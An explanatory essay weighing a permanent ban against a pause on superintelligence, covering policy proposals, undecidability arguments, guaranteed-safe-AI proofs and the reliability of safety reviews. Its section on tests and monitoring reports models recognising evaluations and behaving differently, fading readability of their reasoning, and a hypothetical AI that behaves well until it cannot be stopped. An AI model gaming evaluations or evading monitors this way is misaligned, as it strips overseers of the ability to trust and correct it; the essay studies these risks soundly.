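# Should superintelligence be banned permanently or only paused?

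## What is a permanent ban, and how does it differ from a pause?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches a person across the same tasks. Superintelligence remains theoretical, but many leading AI companies say they want to build it within the next decade. The Future of Life Institute responded in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call to prohibit the technology.

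People who want to stop the development of superintelligence disagree about how long the stop should last. Some want a pause, which is a halt that ends on a stated date or once specified rules are in place. Others want a permanent ban, which is a prohibition meant to last forever. Most proposals fall between the two, and journalists and campaigners call nearly all of them "bans".

The fear behind these demands is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend and to keep doing so as it grows more capable. Pessimists in this debate think that aligning a superintelligence is very hard, or that nobody can work out how to do it before companies could build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a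 nonprofit at the pessimistic end of the field, sets out the reasoning. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can set a goal by editing those numbers by hand. Developers still fail at easier tasks, such as keeping users from tricking a model into forbidden answers or keeping the model from lying. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. By the time such failures appeared, humans might be unable to recover from them.

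Experts share this fear to different degrees. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Other people see such talk as more hype for the AI industry and would rather discuss the technology's effects on a human scale, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

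The proposals repeatedly measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed by computers during the run. Scher and colleagues would set a legal limit, called a compute threshold, that forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much to train its R1 model.

### Four durations

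A pause with an end date expires automatically, so development resumes unless supporters of the halt get it extended. A pause that lasts until new safety rules exist continues until the regulator writes them, which lets the regulator decide when it ends. If the agency never finished its rules, the pause could last for years, even though no legislator had voted for a long one.

A conditional ban holds until stated conditions are met, such as scientific consensus on safety. Whoever has the authority to judge those conditions decides when the ban ends. If the text of the ban doesn't name a judge, governments will have to appoint one or argue about who it should be. The ban stays in place if no one acts, so the people who want to build superintelligence must produce the evidence that the conditions have been met.

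An indefinite ban has no end date and no stated exit condition. It stays in force unless later lawmakers lift it, which they may do through the ordinary process and for any reason, including a change of party or a weak economy. States can also change how long a rule lasts. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

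A permanent ban differs from an indefinite one in that its makers intend it never to be lifted, whatever evidence emerges later. They may make it legally harder to lift, for example through a constitutional amendment, or they may pass an ordinary statute and call it permanent. A simple majority can repeal an ordinary statute, so a permanent ban and an indefinite ban can have exactly the same operative text.

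A slowdown is different from both a ban and a pause. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. They want the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, so companies would still build it, but later.

### From relinquishment to the Sanders-Casar bill

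The idea of permanently giving up a technology of this kind is older than the current industry. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that small groups might soon be able to misuse them. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He gave no end date or condition for resuming. He cited the United States' renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

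The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts of intelligent machines had prompted Joy's worries, replied in essays and later in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil thought that giving up whole fields would deprive the world of cures and prosperity, require something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground to less responsible people. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as engineers agreeing never to build machines that can replicate on their own in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore disagreed more about how much to give up than about whether to give up anything. Today's advocates of a ban usually say they would exempt narrow AI, which is built for a limited domain such as predicting protein structures. In effect, they claim that a ban on superintelligence is limited enough to count as fine-grained, but opponents doubt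 this.

The demand for a pause reached a mass audience in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other AI development could continue. The signatories also set a condition with no date attached, writing that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", so the letter is not purely a call for a pause. The leading laboratories did not stop. A week after the letter appeared, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was far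 too little and that the halt should be indefinite and worldwide.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a longer period in 2024. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with policies intended to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement stable, and the last phase would develop a science of powerful AI under human control. The 20 years are a minimum, since ControlAI wants a response that works for "at least 20 years". The last phase reads more like preparation for ending the prohibition than like a permanent renunciation of superintelligence.

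The October 2025 statement sets conditions instead of a time limit. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would therefore stand if scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public still did not want it. The statement includes no test for either condition and names no body to apply one. The prohibition is longer than the halt proposed in the 2023 letter, but in one respect milder. A halt on anything above GPT-4 would have stopped work in progress that same week, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence, read narrowly, stops nothing until a company comes close to building it.

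Article I of MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* flatly prohibits any party from developing superintelligence or seeking to, but the preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions". In their companion report, Scher and colleagues are more explicit about the condition. They call for a halt that lasts as long as it takes to solve the critical problems of alignment, "potentially decades".

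Only a few advocates want a permanent ban. One is Stop AI, a civil-resistance group that blockades the entrances of AI companies and wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. The ban would start at models equal to GPT-4, well below superintelligence. The group argues that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human AI will stay safe forever, and concludes that "we should never build it". It wants to give power over the ban to a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling such an AI is impossible, so that nobody inclined to lift the ban could do so. This is a strange requirement for a regulator, since it would exclude anyone whom new evidence had persuaded that control is possible.

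Accounts of the debate often mention Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, alongside Stop AI. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that humans cannot keep a superintelligence under control. But when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about a pause in 2024, he proposed a conditional one that would last until developers could demonstrate specified safety abilities. He expects that they never will be able to, which would make the pause a permanent ban, but he said they could go ahead if he is wrong.

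In September 2026, a proposal for a permanent ban reached the United States Congress. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced a bill by Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors define by capability, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, gives conditions for ending the pause but none for ending the ban. Combining the two measures addresses a weakness in each, because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, and a pause alone would end with companies free to continue towards superintelligence.

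| Proposal | Place on the scale | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute | Pause | The passing of at least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they must step in |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | Long ban, closest to conditional | No expiry date; 20 years is the minimum | International institutions that do not yet exist |
| The 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute | Conditional ban | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in | No named body |
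| The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Conditional ban | Enough progress on alignment, potentially after decades | A council that the United States and China would lead |
| Yampolskiy's proposal | Conditional in form, permanent if he is right | Proof of control, which he thinks impossible | No named body |
| The proposal by Stop AI | Permanent ban | Nothing | An agency of people who believe control impossible |
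| The ban in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban | No stated condition | A later Congress, if it repeals the law |
| The pause in the same bill | Pause | Safety rules and a review process | The new federal agency |

### What people mean by "ban"

Most of the proposals in the table that are taken for bans include a condition for lifting them. In coverage of the 2025 statement, the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) omits the condition, but the article's first sentence adds that the ban would last until companies can deploy the technology safely. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, signed the statement but denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he called it a proposal to require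 adequate safety measures. Hunt, a Labour peer and former British minister, uses "prohibition", "pause" and "moratorium" for the same conditional demand in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. MIRI's Aaron Scher, whose draft contains the flat prohibition of Article I, described the aim in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* as a treaty "to pause AI development short of superintelligence".

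Even for supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill, a permanent ban may go further than they need. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The sponsors also argue from present facts. Sanders wants to forbid systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar those "too powerful to control". Taken literally, that reasoning would no longer support a ban if somebody learned to control these systems, but the bill would still forbid them because its ban applies to what a system can do, whether or not anyone can control it.

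All these people disagree far more with those who want no prohibition than with one another. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Others prefer licensing or a joint international project. A halt would also have drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues concede many of them: the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would bear costs, the United States would give up its lead, and enforcement would open some routes to authoritarian rule.

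A signatory of the 2025 statement and a member of Stop AI can both support a law that forbids superintelligence today, but they disagree about what would justify repealing it. Stop AI asks for proof that a system will stay safe forever, which no experiment can provide for any technology. The signatories ask for broad scientific consensus on safety, which engineers reach about bridges and aircraft without proving that none will ever fail. The two demands differ less in practice if scientists could not honestly reach that consensus about a mind more capable than their own.

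## Could anyone ever verify that a superintelligence is safe?

The signatories of the 2025 statement would lift their prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely. Whether scientists could ever honestly agree on that depends on what they can find out about such a system. Pessimists make three claims, which they often fail to distinguish. The strongest is that alignment is impossible, so no superintelligence would stay safe. Another is that a safe superintelligence could exist, but nobody could prove that a particular system was safe. The mildest is that people could establish safety only by examining the finished system, when it might be too late to stop it.

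Only the claim that verification is impossible supports a permanent ban without further argument, because no later discovery could change the answer. The claim that safety can't be proved supports one only for people who, like Stop AI, accept nothing less than proof. If evidence of safety can come only from a finished system, a ban that lasts until the evidence exists also prevents anyone from gathering it. Such a ban could last for centuries even if it was meant to be temporary.

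### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The formal argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given computer program will stop or run forever on a given input. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts an endless run. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and they describe it as undecidable because no procedure can answer every case correctly.

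Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes (as opposed to, say, how long its code is) and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Safe behaviour is a property of this type, since some programs are harmless and others are not, so no algorithm can sort all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe ones without error.

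*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) applies these results to superintelligence. It models the machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain the machine, people would need a check, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running R on D will hurt anyone, so that they could block the run if it will.

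To show that this check cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm. It runs any program T on an input I in isolation and, if T stops, carries out a routine that harms people. A check that could always tell whether HaltHarm will hurt anyone could therefore always tell whether T stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

Nobody plans to build HaltHarm, so Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that the state of the world may present it with any program as input. Under these assumptions, predicting its behaviour is at least as hard as predicting the behaviour of every program. They also infer from Rice's theorem that no general test can detect a superintelligence, so people may not know when one has arrived.

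Much depends on their definition of containment, which requires a guard that stops every harmful run and permits every harmless one. A guard that stopped every harmful run and some harmless ones would not meet this definition, but it would keep people safe. It could allow a run only after proving it harmless and block all others, including those it ran out of time to check. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule out such a guard. Blocking harmless runs would lose some usefulness, but neither theorem shows how much.

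### Programs built to be provable

Undecidability rules out only procedures that must work for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially if its makers designed it with the proof in mind. In 2009, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code matches its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is with an example that now partly undercuts their argument. They compare containment to identifying "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with a given number of internal states. No general procedure can identify them. When they wrote, the record for five states was 4,098 symbols, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 other five-state machines never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved all the remaining machines and confirmed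 the record, with a proof that software checked line by line. The six-state case is still open, and solving it would require settling at least one machine whose behavior resembles famous unsolved questions in number theory. People can sometimes solve individual cases of an undecidable problem, but a tiny increase in complexity may make the next case too hard to solve.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no method can verify every possible AI system, since a model could run the verifier on its own code and then misbehave if it had passed. They propose building systems only from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property and keep it when combined. Developers could make an unlimited number of different systems this way, and all of them would have the property.

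Melo and colleagues' main requirement is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network without loops already meets this requirement because it performs a fixed number of steps for each input. If the input is L bits long, somebody could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs, but this is infeasible unless L is very small. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which developers attach a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. This guarantees that the combined system never releases an output the judge rejects.

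An AI agent is harder to handle because it runs a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a step counter or give the agent the utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. They would also limit the agent to about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to analyse each one.

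Melo and colleagues concede that stopping does not make a system aligned and only makes it possible to determine whether it is. Determining this requires a judge, which they assume somebody has already written. Such a judge is easy to write for a program that labels photographs, but a judge for a superintelligence that proposes new drugs or economic policies would have to predict the effects of those proposals, which is most of the original problem. Melo and colleagues refute the argument that Rice's theorem makes safe AI impossible, but they give little help to anyone who wants to verify a superintelligence.

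Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that, with unlimited resources, one fixed, finite system could be checked by exhaustive search. But he points out that chess is also finite, and it has roughly 10^44 positions, too many to search exhaustively.

Gumbau Mezquita's more original argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He represents self-modification as a function Φ that takes the number of the current program and returns the number of its successor. He then asks whether program x and its successor, program Φ(x), are either both safe or both unsafe. If Φ depends only on what a program does and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, Rice's theorem applies again, so no algorithm can answer this question for every x. (The proof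 also needs a technical condition about a program that never produces any output.) He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can hold a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is narrow AI.

This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which again concerns all programs and places almost no restriction on how a system may rewrite itself. Developers could build a system that accepts a change to its code only with a proof that the change preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such schemes sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, and he treats unrestricted self-modification as part of general intelligence. But superintelligence is defined by how well a system performs, and a system might reach that level without unrestricted self-modification. He also states that his result does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

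Gumbau Mezquita objects to having one AI check another, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described the same regress in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Mathematics offers a partial way out, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. An untrusted superintelligence could search for a proof of its own safety, and a checking program short enough for people to read could confirm each step. This would end the regress if people had correctly stated what the AI was supposed to prove.

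### Unpredictability, drift and hidden goals

Other pessimists rely less on theorems. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) begins by arguing that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence even in principle. He thinks the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when extinction is at stake. He deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

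Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every mind anyone could ever design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to supply the proof, but the undecidability theorems cover only the general case of arbitrary programs, and he has to rely on arguments and evidence from several fields for the rest of his case.

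One of those arguments, from Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even with full knowledge of its goals. This is plausible, since anyone who could predict every move of the best chess program could play as well as it does. But a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict that the program will beat a human, so people can sometimes know an outcome without knowing the steps. Unpredictable actions therefore rule out the simplest safety check, in which people work out beforehand what the machine will do and veto anything they dislike, but they do not rule out a guarantee about outcomes.

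The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt went further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that any safety measure will be probabilistic and that a superintelligence will find and exploit the smallest hole. Jan Leike, then a head of AI safety at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the bar is "good enough". Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. At those odds, alignment would be extremely unlikely but not impossible, which is still a strong reason for caution.

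Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that machinery able to maintain and reproduce all its own parts without human help could not be kept safe in the long run. Controlling it would require detecting its effects on the world, comparing them with what humans need and correcting them. Each step has physical limits, so some effects would escape correction. Those that happen to help the machinery survive and spread would accumulate, as in natural selection, even if no AI had that goal. Machines tolerate temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so Ellen concludes that the environment would gradually shift to suit the machines until humans could no longer live in it.

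If Ellen is right, no test or proof at launch would help, because even a system that started out perfectly aligned would end in disaster. His argument therefore supports a permanent ban more directly than any argument based on what we don't know. But selection needs variation, and engineers can copy software almost without error and check it for drift. The disagreement is over whether correcting drift could stay ahead of selection indefinitely, at every level from computer code to the chemistry of factories. Ellen has given reasons to doubt it, but nobody has turned them into an accepted proof. His argument also applies only after humans have stopped maintaining the machines, because until then humans can choose which machines to reproduce.

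The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in a 2024 paper that no amount of testing can establish what an AI has learned. A large model could have learned any of an endless number of functions that agree on every test so far and differ afterwards. For example, the same results fit both "behave well" and "behave well until nobody can stop you". Arvan thinks researchers who inspect the model's insides face the same difficulty, since their observations are finite too. In a formal counterpart to this argument, Gumbau Mezquita claims that any checking scheme that has limited resources and doesn't reject correct evidence would approve some series of systems at every stage, even though they keep violating the safety property.

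In this general form, Arvan's argument is the old philosophical problem of induction, and it applies equally to bridges and medicines. Engineers don't worry that the steel in a bridge will start behaving differently after some arbitrary date, because nothing about steel makes that likely. But an AI might have a reason to change its behaviour. If a capable system wanted something its developers opposed, it would do well to behave during tests so that they didn't retrain it. Finite evidence is therefore a more serious problem for AI than for bridges, and how serious depends on whether real systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it.

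### What tests and monitoring reveal

To learn whether a model would deceive or sabotage its users, developers usually place it in an invented situation and watch what it does. The result is informative only if the model would do the same in real use, and a model that recognizes the test might not. Researchers began to measure this ability to recognize tests, called "evaluation awareness", in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models records of both tests and real use, and the models told the two apart much better than chance, though less well than people did.

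In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to stop acting covertly against their instructions. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered those remarks, the rate of covert actions changed, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. In one of its models, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

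Many recent models reason in ordinary language before they answer, so developers also monitor that reasoning, using people or other programs to check it for signs of trouble. In July 2025 researchers from several leading companies and institutes called this opportunity fragile, because new training methods could make the reasoning harder to read or more misleading. In September 2026 OpenAI issued a statement on reduced monitorability, meaning that reading the reasoning gives less warning than before.

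Models far short of superintelligence can therefore already weaken the tests that people rely on, and better models will probably recognise tests more easily. This makes it harder to reach a scientific consensus by testing alone. But it is weak evidence that a superintelligence's safety can never be verified, because these problems depend partly on how companies currently train models. Anthropic's experiment also shows that researchers can sometimes detect and disrupt a model's awareness of a test.

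Whoever decides to release a system must also understand the evidence that it is safe. In many industries, engineers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and increasingly have AI write the documents. They propose that decision-makers should have to show that they can explain the case, make predictions from it, and challenge and revise it. They applied the method to two scenarios but have not yet tried the tests on actual decision-makers. Their warning matters for the 2025 statement because scientists might one day reach a consensus based on arguments that an AI wrote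 and none of them could fully follow.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If tests cannot settle whether a superintelligence is safe, developers might build systems that come with proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

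The guarantee can be probabilistic, with the verifier proving that the AI's way of choosing actions keeps the probability of violating the specification, as calculated in the world model, below some small number. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because developers don't have to classify every possible AI. They only have to refuse to use any system that lacks a proof. An advanced AI could help build the world model and search for the proof, while people kept control of the specification and the checking program.

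The main objection to a safety proof is that it holds only for a model of the system. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from computer memory. Engineers might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can never change the contents of a certain memory cell. In an attack called rowhammer, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell without the program ever writing to it. The proof was valid, but the diagram left out the physics that made the attack possible. A misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to look for omissions like this, and it would be better at finding them than any human attacker.

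The omissions are likely to be larger when the AI acts outside a computer. A proof that a new molecule is safe to release would need a world model that covers human biology, and a proof that a political plan is safe would need one that covers human reactions. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* quotes an earlier warning by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues that it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter. Seshia nevertheless became a co-author of the 2024 programme, whose supporters answer part of the objection. A world model can include wide margins of uncertainty, and engineers can switch to a simpler backup system when observations contradict the model. These precautions help more with quantities that people know they have measured badly than with a mechanism nobody has thought of, which would be missing from the model and might go unnoticed until something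 exploits it.

For this reason the programme looks more promising for an AI that runs an electricity grid than for one that can act anywhere in the world. Melo and colleagues place their work alongside a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that calls provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for mathematical proof, which they think no one could supply. They object to building superintelligence because they think the evidence for its safety falls far below even an ordinary engineering standard.

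### Does somebody have to build it first?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes the prohibition, also claims that safety can be shown only after the system exists. In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, which Liron Shapira's podcast published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, he argued, only a specially approved group could do that work, which might create a monopoly run by a cartel of governments. Ball had already called this the worst possible way to build superintelligence, according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

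Tegmark replied that other industries already have to show that their products are safe enough before selling them. A drug company must measure a medicine's benefits and side effects and persuade independent experts that it does more good than harm. He said a nuclear power company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

The comparison with medicines partly supports Ball. A company has to make a drug before it can test it, and the trial is acceptable because any harm is limited to a small number of volunteers. No one can guarantee such a limit for a superintelligence. The comparison with reactors supports Tegmark more, because engineers can use physics to estimate the risk from a design before they build it. No comparable theory exists for an AI that gets its behaviour from training. On this reading, the statement's first condition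 requires scientists to develop such a theory before anyone builds the system, which may take a long time but is not circular.

Ball also objected that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and never for proof that the plane won't crash. He doubts that anyone can say what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that regulators could list unacceptable outcomes and leave companies to work out how to exclude them. But such a list would only specify what companies have to show, and the dispute is about whether they could show it.

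Researchers could also avoid some of the circularity by studying weaker systems, from which they could learn a good deal about how training shapes goals. Ball seems to allow for this when he talks about building large parts of the thing. But researchers still could not be sure that their findings would hold for a superintelligence. A system that cannot escape human control may behave well because it has no alternative, and its good behaviour would then be little guide to how a system that could escape would act. This problem would exist even without a ban. If people cannot know whether a superintelligence is safe until it is running, every company that builds one is taking a risk on everyone else's behalf. Ball accepts that risk more readily than Tegmark does because he thinks disaster is less likely and expects society to adapt as the technology gradually improves.

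Some supporters of the statement don't think a superintelligence should have to be proven safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, collected the early exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He doubts that anyone could ever prove this and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, since never building a superintelligence would also have large downsides.

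A ban with no condition for lifting it avoids Ball's objection, because nobody would need an approved laboratory to find out whether the condition had been met. In an exchange that Mowshowitz records, Ball himself wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that humanity should never build superintelligence, and that the words "until proven safe" troubled him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement, was surprised, because he had imagined that the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

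## If safety cannot be verified, does it follow that superintelligence should never be built?

Someone can believe that nobody will ever verify a superintelligence's safety and still want companies to build one, if the likely benefits seem large enough. Getting from doubts about verification to a permanent ban takes further claims about the stakes, the benefits and how laws behave over time. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions:

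1. A misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future.
2. Nobody can currently verify that a superintelligence would be aligned.
3. Nobody will ever be able to.
4. No benefit could justify building one without verification.
5. So nobody should ever build one.
6. If a ban includes a way to lift it, somebody will eventually lift it by mistake.
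7. So the ban should be permanent, with no exit.

Barrett and colleagues similarly divide the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separating the claim that building superintelligence causes catastrophe from the broader claim that a treaty needs, which is that countries should shut down frontier AI development now. The broader claim is about the present and doesn't settle what should happen in later centuries. Anyone who thinks that a misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic, and that nobody can yet check for misalignment, has good reason to stop companies from building one today, but justifying a permanent ban requires the other three premises.

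### "Not soon" and "never"

*Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues for an international prohibition on the grounds that "there is no technical solution in sight". Hunt made a much stronger claim in Scientific American, citing a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy: we now know the alignment problem has no solution. These claims justify different laws. A halt makes sense if a solution is missing and might still be found, whether that takes five years or two centuries, but waiting for one is pointless if none can exist.

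Most pessimists argue that no one has solved the safety problems. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher warned that a plan to race ahead of China might give researchers only a couple of months to solve them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

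The undecidability theorems do not establish that superintelligence should never be built, so advocates of a permanent ban have to predict that all future research will fail, including research by people who understand minds and computation far better than anyone does today. The past decade gives some reason to doubt such predictions. Critics of the pessimists point out that, according to influential arguments from 2013 and 2014, human values would be very hard to convey to a machine, yet language models now describe those values about as well as an ordinary adult. Pessimists answer that a system can understand what people value without caring about it. They may be right, but a permanent ban would still depend on a forecast staying correct for centuries, despite similar surprises.

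### How reliable would a safety review have to be?

"Verification" sounds like something people either have or lack, but a real review would only shift the odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 10% of candidate systems are aligned and that a safety review passes 80% of those. If the review also wrongly passes a share f of the misaligned systems, then

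P(aligned, given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × f).

Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are aligned, and 80 of those pass the review. If the review also wrongly passes 20% of the 900 misaligned systems, another 180 get through, so only 80 of the 260 systems that pass are aligned, or about 31%. If it wrongly passes 5%, 45 misaligned systems get through and the aligned share rises to 64%. If it wrongly passes 0.1%, about one gets through and the share rises to 99%. The table adds cases in which alignment is harder or easier.

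| Share of misaligned systems that wrongly pass | If 1% of candidates are aligned | If 10% are aligned | If 50% are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

The reliability of the review therefore matters as much as whether developers can solve alignment. A system that passes an excellent review is 89% likely to be aligned even if only one candidate in a hundred is, compared with 80% for a system that passes a poor review when half the candidates are aligned. A pessimist about alignment could in principle accept a system that had passed a good enough review.

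Getting the error rate down to 0.1%, and confirming that it is that low, would be extremely hard. To be 95% confident by testing alone, reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 misaligned superintelligences and catch every one. A superintelligence might also recognise the review and behave well until it ended. If misaligned systems passed as often as aligned ones, the probability that a system was misaligned would still be 10% after it passed. Repeated attempts would also raise the risk. With an error rate of 5%, a company that submitted 14 misaligned systems would have a better than even chance of getting at least one approved.

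Reviewers can also share a mistake. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay almost inert. Other experts with the same understanding of lithium would have approved the forecast.

Even if 99% of approved systems were aligned, each approval would carry a 1% risk of misalignment. If misalignment meant extinction, the expected toll would be about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Whether anyone could accept that risk depends on what they would get in return.

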